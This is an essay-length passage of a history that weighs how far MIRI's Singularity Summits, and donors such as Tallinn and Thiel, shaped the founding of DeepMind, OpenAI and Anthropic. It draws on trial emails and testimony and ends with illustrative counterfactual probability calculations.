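Tallinn has now given MIRI slightly more than Thiel did. MIRI lists his total as $1,631,447, which includes matching money that his gifts attracted.

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005, and he was looking for something to do. The 2018 Popular Science profile *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. He wrote a program to collect everything else Yudkowsky had put online, sort it by date and format it for his iPhone, and then spent most of a year reading it. Yudkowsky had written that essay as a teenager, when he still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, so it may have caught Tallinn's interest, but his fear of AI more likely came from the later pieces.

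Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky. They met in March 2009 at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, near San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave the institute $5,000.

Tallinn told the story himself at an AI safety conference that Tegmark hosted in January 2015, and he didn't mention the Summit. He said programmers learn to trust logic. He thinks that if an argument could, at least in principle, be turned into code, people should judge it regardless of who makes it. Someone who thinks this way doesn't need famous speakers to take an idea seriously. Tallinn found that most influential people judge arguments by their source, so he began using his own reputation to get people to consider the institute's ideas.

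The writings therefore came about four years before Tallinn's first Summit talk, in October 2011. It's harder to say what the Summit added. In May 2011 Karnofsky, who was still deciding whether donors should support the institute, interviewed Tallinn by phone. According to the notes by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn thought the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, and he also valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread such ideas. He evidently approved of the conference before he spoke at it, and may already have attended one. But in 2018 Popular Science put his gifts to the institute at a little over $600,000, so he seems to have given more than half of his total at least five years after the last Summit. The Summit strengthened his contact with the institute, but not by much.

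The third person on the call was Dario Amodei, then a young biophysicist, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later. Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built. He said there might be no bomb, or the steps that looked like defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

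Karnofsky had a more specific doubt, which he and Tallinn argued about by email for the next month. He imagined an AI that would predict the consequences of every possible action and report the best one, but leave a person to carry it out, just as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He argued that such a system wouldn't need friendly goals because it wouldn't act on its own.

Tallinn replied that somebody could easily make the machine act by adding a simple program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried that action out. He also expected the owner to ask it how to improve its own code, which would start an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky agreed that the extra program would probably be easy to write, but didn't see why a sensible owner would want to give up control. He was more worried about a greedy or malicious owner, who would have no interest in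 Friendly AI research anyway.

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has given MIRI $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much as Thiel or Tallinn gave. So the institute's largest named donor came to it through a charity review. Amodei also came into contact with Tallinn, who later invested in Anthropic, through that review rather than through a Summit.

Tallinn met Hassabis outside the Summits too. In early 2011, months before that year's Summit in October, he saw Hassabis present his research at a conference, approached him and began the conversation that led to Tallinn's investment in DeepMind. The conference may have been the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford, which Tallinn had mentioned to Karnofsky. Tallinn and Legg both knew people at the institute who could have arranged an introduction, but Tallinn didn't need one because, as his friend Vassar pointed out,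 having built Skype gave him "a reason to be in the room".

Tallinn invested in AI companies mainly so that he could "hang around in their kitchen and talk about AI safety". At DeepMind, he and Nosek promoted safety concerns, which Tallinn thought the team took seriously.

Tallinn and Vassar also started MetaMed, a company that researched clients' medical conditions, and Thiel invested $500,000 in it, according to *Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder, on biomonitors, existential risk*, a newspaper interview. MetaMed launched within two years of the 2011 Summit, where all three men had spoken. The deal could have come about through their many other connections, so the shared programme explains very little. Thiel and Tallinn were both major supporters of the institute, which Vassar had run, and both had money in DeepMind.

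### Tegmark and the risk organisations

Tallinn helped to found two organisations that work on threats to humanity's survival. The first, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, began with a taxi ride he shared with the philosopher Huw Price in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Price recalls in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer.

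Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the astronomer whose gloomy estimate Bostrom had quoted at the first Summit. The three men founded the centre in 2012 with nearly $200,000 from Tallinn, who wanted Cambridge's name behind the subject. Tallinn has joked that the centre's main achievement is to answer the question "existential risks? says who?" Apparently he thought the subject still wasn't respectable enough after six years of Summits.

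The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, might owe more to the conference. The institute's *Our people* lists Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, as founder and chair, and Tallinn as a board member. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also names Tallinn as a co-founder. Both men spoke at the 2011 Summit in New York. Tegmark's talk was called "The Future of Life: A Cosmic Perspective", so the institute's name may also come from that Summit.

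Tegmark was interested in existential risk before the first Summit. In 2005 he and Bostrom published a short paper in *Nature* on the odds of a cosmic disaster destroying the Earth. He might have met Tallinn at a Summit. In his 2015 talk, Tallinn called Tegmark one of the most cheerful and charming people he knew in the field, but didn't explain how they had met. By 2011 Tallinn was travelling widely to talk about AI risk, and both men knew Bostrom, so they could easily have met somewhere else.

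If they did meet in New York, that would matter because their organisation quickly became influential. It ran the 2015 conference where Tallinn told his story. According to *The Scouts*, a podcast episode, Tegmark organised the conference because people who believed in AGI had started fighting over whether it would be wonderful or disastrous. Some of the worried people, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, worked outside AI research, and many of the researchers either ignored them or felt threatened.

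DeepMind helped to organise the meeting and signed an open letter calling for AI that is "robust and beneficial". Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million the same year. The institute has since given $412,252 to MIRI, which organised the Summit where the two founders may have met.

### Olah, Vicarious and Google

Christopher Olah was a young programmer from Toronto with no degree when he spoke at the 2012 Summit. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and is known for studying what goes on inside neural networks.

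He probably got onto the programme through Thiel. The Thiel Fellowship pays young people $100,000 over two years to work on their own projects instead of studying. The Thiel Foundation's 2014 tax filing shows payments of $25,000, or six months' money, to each of Olah, James Koppel and Noor Siddiqui, who had all spoken at the 2012 Summit. If these payments covered the last six months of two-year fellowships, all three became fellows in the middle of 2012, a few months before the conference. Since three new fellows spoke on one short programme, somebody connected with the fellowship probably suggested them.

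Olah's talk therefore looks more like a result of Thiel's giving than the start of Olah's career in AI labs. He later worked at Google alongside Amodei. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a widely read 2016 paper, lists them as its first two authors. Their time at Google explains much better than the Summit does how two of Anthropic's founders came to work together.

Thiel could also bring the institute a donor without a Summit. The same filing shows that his foundation paid $29,167, or seven months of funding, to Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin never spoke at a Summit, but he has given MIRI $5.4 million, more than three times Thiel's own total.

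Like DeepMind, Vicarious was a young company that wanted to build AGI using principles from the brain, and Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested in it. By the usual account, though, Founders Fund was already among the backers when the Californian company launched in February 2011, eight months before two of its people, Dileep George and Scott Brown, spoke at the Summit. Brown already knew the firm because he had been an entrepreneur in residence there, supported by the firm while he looked for a company to start.

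Founders Fund invested in Vicarious again in August 2012, as part of a $15 million round. The firm already owned part of Vicarious and had easier ways to hear from its founders than the Summit, though the Summit could have helped. Thiel had also backed Aubrey de Grey before de Grey's first Summit talk in 2009, pledging $3.5 million for his anti-ageing research in 2006.

Tallinn later bought a smaller stake in Vicarious so he could talk to its staff about safety, and the company signed the 2015 open letter. In 2022 Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought Vicarious, and George's research team joined DeepMind.

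Norvig was already Google's director of research when he first spoke at a Summit, where he questioned the forecasts, but there are signs that he took the arguments about danger seriously. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook he wrote with Stuart Russell, came out at the end of 2009. It discusses Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI and Omohundro's worry that even a chess program could be dangerous. Norvig had been on the 2007 programme with both of them and may have first come across the ideas there. But the textbook cites their published papers, and Russell, who later became prominent in warning about AI risk, could just as easily have added the passage.

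Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering in December 2012, two months after he and Norvig both spoke at the last Summit. The timing is probably a coincidence. Robert Hof reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2013 that Kurzweil met Larry Page in July 2012 to discuss his next book, which Page had read in draft. Kurzweil wanted to start a company to build the kind of intelligent machine it described, and Page persuaded him to do it at Google.

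## Can OpenAI and Anthropic be traced to the Summits?

People usually connect OpenAI with the Summit through DeepMind. Thiel's money got DeepMind started, its results attracted Google, and when Google bought it, Musk feared that Larry Page would control the first AGI. In December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI as a rival lab. The evidence for most of these steps is good. But Altman had his own reasons for wanting a lab, and he seems to have proposed it before the quarrel with Page that Musk now says caused it. Anthropic's link to the Summit is one step less direct, since most of its founders came from OpenAI.

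### Musk's fear of DeepMind

Hassabis, who had met Musk through Founders Fund, warned him about superintelligence at their SpaceX lunch, so the chain of contacts from the Summit weekend to Musk is fairly short. Musk turned against Hassabis after DeepMind chose Google over him in early 2014. According to *Book review*, he called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on.

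The emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are better evidence, because he wrote them at the time. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the trial exhibits, quotes him explaining that the name stood for the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress". In an email from the same month, which OpenAI (2024) published, he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

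In September 2017 Brockman and the lab's leading scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they too worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In early 2018 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, urged him to find some way to slow Hassabis down, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Except for "Freemind", these messages date from after the founding, so they are better evidence of what drove the lab once it existed than of why it began.

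DeepMind and its owner, Google, also influenced the form OpenAI took. Musk testified that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source nonprofit" (Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Brockman testified that being a nonprofit gave the lab "moral high ground" over rivals such as DeepMind (askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*).

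### Altman's proposal

Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which gives start-ups some money and a lot of advice in return for shares. In February 2014, a few weeks after the DeepMind sale became public, he wrote on his blog that AI probably wouldn't work, but that most people were too pessimistic about it. He thought that AGI would be the biggest development in technology ever if it did work. The sale may have prompted the post, though many people in Silicon Valley were already talking about neural networks by then.

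Altman could easily have heard about DeepMind from Thiel, who had supplied much of the money for Altman's first investment fund in 2012. Thiel was also a part-time partner at YC by June 2015, when Altman described him as "very involved". The two very likely discussed DeepMind at some point. But Google had just bought the company, so Altman could have heard about it without Thiel.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would pay its researchers like start-up employees but give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

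A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building, aiming to create the first general AI. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it when the right course wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the released messages, including both exchanges.

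| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind becomes public |
| February 2014 | Altman blogs about AGI |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman proposes a lab to Musk |
| 24 June 2015 | Musk agrees to Altman's plan |
| July 2015 | Musk and Page quarrel at Musk's birthday party |
| 14 August 2015 | DeepMind's safety board meets at SpaceX |
| Summer 2015 | Musk and Altman dine with researchers at the Rosewood hotel |
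| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces itself |

### The quarrel with Page

The quarrel took place beside a fire pit at a resort in Napa Valley, where Musk was celebrating his 44th birthday. Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who were there. Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

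In April 2026 Musk testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). But if the party was in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan when Page insulted him.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places Musk's argument with Page at an earlier birthday party, in 2013, which would leave plenty of time for it to influence him. The two men may well have had the same argument more than once. Musk, though, told the court that his worries crystallised in a 2015 meeting with Page, and he may have compressed several years of disagreement into one story. In any case, the first proposal in the released emails is Altman's, and it doesn't mention Page.

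Musk also had a reason to tell the story this way in court. He was suing Altman and Brockman for turning a charity into a business, and his case was stronger if OpenAI had begun as an attempt to save humanity from Google. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that in May an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The verdict is little evidence of how the lab began, since the case was about what its founders later did with it.

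The accounts also disagree about when Musk and Page's friendship ended. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. In sworn testimony before the trial, Musk said that Page stopped talking to him when Sutskever left Google for OpenAI, which happened that December. If Musk is right, the break resulted from OpenAI's founding and can't have been a reason for it.

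### The meeting at SpaceX and the dinner

DeepMind's safety board met beside Musk's office at SpaceX in August 2015. Musk had committed to a rival lab, at least by email, seven weeks earlier. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended and, like Musk, went on to back OpenAI. Both men heard DeepMind's plans, and *Book review* quotes Mallaby's judgement that they used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis, who had invited them in good faith.

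The emails strengthen Hassabis's complaint. They also make it unlikely that Musk got the idea of a rival lab from anything he heard that day, although it may have made him more determined. The meeting was perhaps more important for DeepMind, because Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work on AGI in a single project, and he had just shown his plans to people who were about to start another one.

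That summer, a few weeks after the party by the Times's account, Musk and Altman had dinner with several researchers at the Rosewood, a hotel in Silicon Valley. Metz and colleagues say this dinner "led to the creation" of OpenAI. Altman and Musk already agreed on what they wanted, but neither was an AI researcher and they had nobody to do the work, so it might be more accurate to say that the dinner gave them a team.

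Altman nearly gave up on starting a lab. He testified that it had seemed hopeless because Google was so far ahead, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, he warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and asked whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Sutskever gave his final answer that day.

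OpenAI's launch announcement said that its donors had committed $1 billion and named Thiel among them. He had therefore promised money to the Singularity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI, which makes him the most direct personal link between the Summit and the new lab. But he knew Altman through start-ups, and the main donor was Musk. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Musk's contribution at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million at the start (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

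### What Altman credited to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in it, "helped deepmind get funded" and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman should know, but his post was partly a tease, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky had spent years warning that AGI would kill everyone, and two months earlier he had come close to blaming people like Altman for it. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the post, interpreted it as retaliation. Being told that he had brought AGI closer would especially annoy Yudkowsky, so Altman had some reason to exaggerate.

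Altman wasn't in a position to see DeepMind get funded. In August 2010 he was running Loopt, a start-up that let people share their location with friends. He could have heard the story from Thiel, who was there, or read it in the New York Times, where Cade Metz had reported Yudkowsky's introduction two years before the post. The claim is probably true, but Altman's post adds very little evidence for it.

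He is a much better witness to the decision to start OpenAI, since he took part in it. But the 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* don't mention Yudkowsky, his institute or the Summit. That isn't conclusive, because people rarely explain in a business email where they got their assumptions.

There are other signs of the institute's influence. When Altman wrote two blog posts about the dangers of machine intelligence in early 2015, he thanked Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Muehlhauser, who was then still running the institute, for reading drafts. Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is blacked out in the released emails wrote to Musk that giving AI away might be very dangerous, and linked to a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with Yudkowsky's readers. Sutskever replied that the post was about a "hard takeoff", a very fast intelligence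 explosion, and agreed that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. So OpenAI's founders knew the institute's arguments and took them seriously enough to consider publishing less.

But anyone could read those arguments online. Tallinn had found them without going to a Summit, and neither Altman nor Musk ever spoke at one. If Altman's post is entirely accurate, Yudkowsky deserves a large share of the credit for OpenAI, but only the DeepMind funding it mentions can be traced to a Summit.

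### Image recognition, a book and a conference

After their 2012 image-recognition result, Hinton and two of his students, including Sutskever, moved from a university laboratory in Toronto to Google through an auction. Musk later called Sutskever the "most crucial recruit" to OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year from Google to join. The Summit played no part in these events.

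Large companies concluded from the same result that neural networks were worth a great deal of money. By early 2016 Brockman was reporting that Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus some YC stock. It needed something other than money to attract people, and a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity was a good answer to both that problem and Musk's fears.

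Google's lead didn't depend on DeepMind alone either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in his pre-trial testimony that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, and noted that it had its own research group, Google Brain, as well as DeepMind. In his first email to Musk, Altman named only Google, and he could have written much the same email if Google had never bought DeepMind. It is harder to imagine Musk's emails without DeepMind.

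Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a 2015 post, Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. So both men had read, or at least admired, the case for worrying about superintelligence before they discussed starting a lab.

The book owes a lot to Omohundro's work on AI drives and cites Yudkowsky often. Both spoke at Summits, as did Bostrom, but all three had put their main ideas in writing before presenting them there. The conference may have helped them keep in touch, but no step in the book's argument seems to have depended on it.

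The Future of Life Institute held its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, less than five months before Altman's email. How much the Summit contributed to the institute depends on whether Tegmark and Tallinn first met in New York in 2011, which nobody has established. Musk attended the conference and donated to the institute afterward. He was already alarmed about AI, so the conference probably influenced him less than it influenced the researchers, who could now discuss its dangers without seeming eccentric. That would have made it easier to recruit them to a lab that promised safe AGI.

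### Anthropic

Anthropic began with a dispute inside OpenAI. Amodei led the work on GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network that learns to write by analysing enormous amounts of text). OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and Amodei thought the deal was making the lab too commercial. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out. They failed and left, and in 2021 a group of about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic.

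The Summit had no direct part in that dispute. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so any influence the Summit had on OpenAI's founding also contributed indirectly to Anthropic's. In July 2026 Musk said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had accelerated the race he hoped to slow down, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

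Tallinn is a second link. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, and named him as the lead investor, but didn't say how much he contributed. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

Tallinn had become interested in AI safety through Yudkowsky's essays, and had come into contact with Amodei through Karnofsky's review of the Singularity Institute. It is therefore reasonable to say that the institute influenced Anthropic's first big investor, but the case that the conference did is much weaker.

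Karnofsky is another such connection. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, not far short of Musk's total. Later that year, Zilis told Musk that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might offer more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and a co-founder of Anthropic, and now works there, according to The Verge.

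Olah is the only Anthropic founder known to have spoken at a Summit, and he had also worked with Amodei at Google. Tallinn's money mattered most at the beginning. Two years after the split from OpenAI, Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, together nearly fifty times the round Tallinn had led.

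## Did the Summit make DeepMind and the race to AGI come sooner?

People who credit the Summit with DeepMind can mean that without the conference the company might never have existed, might have started later, or might have started at about the same time with other backers and become a different sort of company. There is good evidence that it would have been a different company and fair evidence that it would have started later, but it is hard to show that it would never have existed.

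The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing only the 2010 Summit or all of them. Without the 2010 Summit, Hassabis and Legg could have approached Thiel at the October 2011 Summit in New York, where he spoke. With no Summits at all, they would have lost that chance too. But Thiel would still have known Yudkowsky, because Thiel started giving to the institute before the first Summit.

### Would DeepMind have existed at all?

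Hassabis later recalled that "finding initial funding for this was very hard." Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an angel investor's blog, quotes him and adds that almost everyone he pitched to said no. The blogger, who looks at a couple of thousand start-ups a year, thinks the refusals were reasonable because DeepMind had no product and no revenue.

Neither Tremendous nor the fuller histories of the company name an investor who refused before August 2010, or one who made a rival offer. The story of the refusals also fits poorly with Mallaby's remark that there was "no plan B". If Hassabis spent a year preparing for Thiel and had nobody else in mind, many of the refusals probably came later, while he was filling the rest of the first funding round or raising the next two. Hindsight also makes a story about short-sighted investors more appealing.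 Hodson puts the early backers' return at 5,000%, so anyone who turned down a £100,000 stake missed out on about £5 million.

Ben Goertzel's experience is better evidence that money for AGI was scarce, because he described it at the time. In October 2010, two months after the Summit, he wrote in a blog post, *What would it take to move rapidly*, that his company, Novamente, could still pay for a small amount of work on OpenCog, his AGI project, by fitting it into jobs for customers. He also described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress towards AGI, and said his view of what was needed had hardly changed in five years.

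Goertzel was on the same Summit programme as Thiel in 2007, so speaking at the conference wasn't enough to get an AGI project funded. Something else must have helped Hassabis and Legg, whether it was their introduction to Thiel, their plan or the impression they made.

Being in Britain also made it harder for DeepMind's founders to raise money in 2010. Hassabis told Fortune that American venture capital firms and technology companies have since invested in Britain, and that many now have their European head offices there. He credited this partly to DeepMind's success.

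But Hassabis and Legg had other ways to reach Thiel. Legg already knew people at the institute, and Yudkowsky could have introduced them by email. Yet Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak, which suggests that the other ways weren't so easy. Perhaps Legg didn't know Yudkowsky well enough to ask, or perhaps he and Hassabis thought Thiel would ignore an email from two unknown academics in London. Either explanation leaves the Summit with some of the credit.

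Thiel's firm was also open to AGI companies it hadn't met through the Summit, since it reportedly backed Vicarious before anyone from that company had spoken at one. But Vicarious was Californian and already had a contact at the firm, so DeepMind needed a better introduction than Vicarious did.

Jaan Tallinn is the most likely replacement. He approached Hassabis at a conference in early 2011, with no help from the Summit. Hassabis was presenting his research there, and might well have done so even without a company. So if Hassabis had found no backer in 2010, he would probably have met a sympathetic investor about six months later. Tallinn was less rich than Thiel, but he had money to invest and knew people who could introduce Hassabis to Thiel.

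Thiel supplied £1.4 million of a £2 million round, and other investors supplied the remaining £600,000. That is only weak evidence that DeepMind could have raised money without him, since small investors often wait for a big one to commit.

DeepMind would probably have existed in some form without the Summit. If it hadn't, Hassabis and Legg would most likely have spent a year or two trying to start it, then given up and stayed in their university jobs. After the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, large companies started competing to hire people who understood neural networks, and one of these companies might have hired both men. They could then have been working at Google by 2014 anyway, but without the fifty or so researchers they actually gathered around a plan to build AGI.

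### How much later might it have started?

Tallinn could have provided some money in 2011. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was another possible source by August 2012, when it joined Founders Fund in the $15 million round for Vicarious. A delay of six months to two years therefore seems plausible, if the money came at all.

A two-year delay could have seriously hurt DeepMind. Hassabis expected to have the field to himself for four or five years, and the delay would have used up nearly half of that time. DeepMind's Atari program appeared in 2013 and helped to attract Larry Page. If the work had started two years later and gone at the same speed, Google would have had little to judge DeepMind by in January 2014 except its plan and its talented staff.

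A DeepMind founded later might have moved faster, however. The founders began two years before the image-recognition breakthrough. A company that started in 2012 would have known from the start which methods looked promising, so a two-year delay in founding DeepMind might have delayed its results by only a year.

If DeepMind had started later, AGI would not necessarily come later. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a 2009 survey by Baum and colleagues of 21 people who attended that year's AGI conference. The median respondent thought there was a 50% chance that AI would pass the Turing test, which means passing for a person in conversation, by 2040. Asking respondents to imagine $100 billion in funding (or, for some, only $1 billion because of a typo) moved their forecasts by only a few years.

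If $100 billion would bring AGI a few years closer, Thiel's $2 million or so can't have made much difference directly. But that estimate comes from only 21 people, who probably underestimated what money can do. The language models of the following decade improved largely because companies spent enormous sums on computing power. DeepMind helped bring about some of that spending, because Google thought it was worth funding and other people feared it.

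DeepMind didn't supply most of the technology behind those language models. Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, the type of neural network they use, and OpenAI was the first to build very large ones. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Mallaby's biography in *Book review*, writes that in about 2019 DeepMind underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as their builders add data and computing power, and fell behind for a while. So if DeepMind brought AGI closer, it probably did so largely by provoking competitors.

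### A different company

Besides investing in DeepMind, Founders Fund gave it a board member, Nosek, who promoted safety there, and Hassabis met Musk through one of the firm's conferences. The same £1.4 million from another investor would have paid the same salaries but wouldn't have brought DeepMind Nosek or Musk.

An ordinary venture capital firm would also have wanted a product sooner. Hassabis might have had to sell games or hospital software, which could have left less time for general research. If Tallinn had been the main backer, safety would have had at least as prominent an advocate, but the company would probably have been smaller.

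A more patient investor might have kept DeepMind independent. Founders Fund declined to lead the third round, and the company was for sale within about a year. McCluskey points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent laboratories, although it was hard. But the market was easier by then, because investors had seen DeepMind's results and what Google had paid for the company. OpenAI also had a billionaire co-founder from the start.

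Musk matters most to what came later. If he hadn't met Hassabis through Founders Fund, he might not have invested in DeepMind or felt so strongly that the wrong people controlled it. So even if Hassabis had raised the same money at the same time from someone else, one of the main reasons for founding OpenAI might not have existed.

### A worked example

Arguments like these are easier to compare with numbers attached. The following figures are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

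Suppose that DeepMind had a 50% chance of getting comparable funding without the Summit, and would not have existed otherwise. Suppose also that OpenAI was certain to be founded if DeepMind existed, and had a 40% chance if it didn't. Then without the Summit, there was a 30% chance that OpenAI would not have been founded (50% × 60%).

If *p* is the chance of comparable funding and *q* is the chance of OpenAI without DeepMind, the Summit's share in OpenAI is

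(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

The result moves a great deal with the inputs.

| Chance of comparable funding without the Summit | If OpenAI was 20% likely without DeepMind | If 40% likely | If 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 48% | 24% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| 80% | 16% | 12% | 6% |

The estimate is about 64% for someone who believes there was no backup plan and accepts Musk's courtroom account of why OpenAI exists. It drops to about 6% for someone who thinks Yudkowsky or Tallinn would soon have brought Hassabis to Thiel, and who notes that Altman's first email to Musk named only Google. The evidence on both points favours the lower figures in the table. But a tenfold range is too wide to settle the question, and the calculation is mainly useful for showing which step two people disagree about.

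Each further step reduces the Summit's share. If there was a 30% chance that Anthropic's founders would have started a similar lab without OpenAI, the Summit's share in Anthropic falls from 30% to 21% (0.3 × 0.7).

The sum also leaves out several factors, including DeepMind's contact with Musk. It assumes that any comparably funded DeepMind would have led to OpenAI, but one that never met Musk might not have. If OpenAI follows in only 75% of the worlds where DeepMind gets its money from somebody else, it exists in 37.5 of the first 50 worlds and 20 of the others, and the Summit's share rises from 30% to 42.5%.

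It also treats the two chances as independent, and they probably aren't. If interest in AI was about to take off anyway, both DeepMind's funding and a lab like OpenAI were more likely. For example, there might be a 50% chance that interest was about to take off. If it was, the two chances might be 80% and 60%, giving a share of 8%. If it wasn't, both might be 20%, giving a share of 64%. The chances still average 50% and 40%, as in the original example, but the average share is now 36%.

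Delay doesn't appear in the sum at all, since DeepMind either gets its money or doesn't. A separate sum can deal with that. If there was a 50% chance of no delay, a 30% chance of one year and a 20% chance of two, the average delay to DeepMind is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 years, or a little over eight months. (These numbers are invented as well, and they leave out the possibility that DeepMind never started.)

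A share of 30% doesn't mean 30% of the credit, because an event can have many necessary causes and their shares can add up to far more than 100%. If OpenAI couldn't have existed without Altman, his share is 100% by the same method, and if it also couldn't have existed without Musk, Musk's is too.

### The charge against the people who feared AGI

The institute that ran the Summit didn't want anyone to build AGI until people knew how to make it safe. If the conference brought DeepMind's founding forward by even a few months, the institute worked against its own aim. *Book review*, the newsletter Transformer's review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, argues that Thiel's investment "helped launch the AI race that [Yudkowsky] had spent years warning against". A profile in the Indian newspaper DT Next says Google owes "some of its AI success to Yudkowsky". Altman had already made the same point, partly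 to tease Yudkowsky.

Some people close to the institute saw the danger early. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a discussion post prompted by the $15 million for Vicarious, describes a scenario in which the deal leads to $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that paid for basic research on making AI more capable, at about $100,000 per person per year, it would fund 1,500 person-years of work. The post treats this as close to a worst case, but the estimate was far too low. Amazon and Google later put more than ten times the $450 million into Anthropic alone.

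In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, write that the institute had some effects they now regard with "ambivalence or regret". Their first example is that it introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference it organised. Yudkowsky made that introduction, so this is the best available evidence that it happened. But he and Soares don't say whether they think DeepMind would have found the money without it.

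Their other example is Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. They reply in a footnote that, if this is true, it happened despite Yudkowsky's objection that OpenAI was "a terrible, terrible idea". He had already written on Twitter in 2021 that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought researchers had been starting to cooperate and that OpenAI ended that. He has been much harsher about OpenAI than about DeepMind, which makes sense if he mainly objects to the race, since a race needs at least two competitors.

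Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a partial defence, which moves some of the blame to the builders. They say that, years before today's AI companies existed, people who wanted to build really intelligent machines knew the institute's warnings as the ones they had to dismiss. This doesn't describe Legg very well, since he had accepted much of the warning and went ahead anyway.

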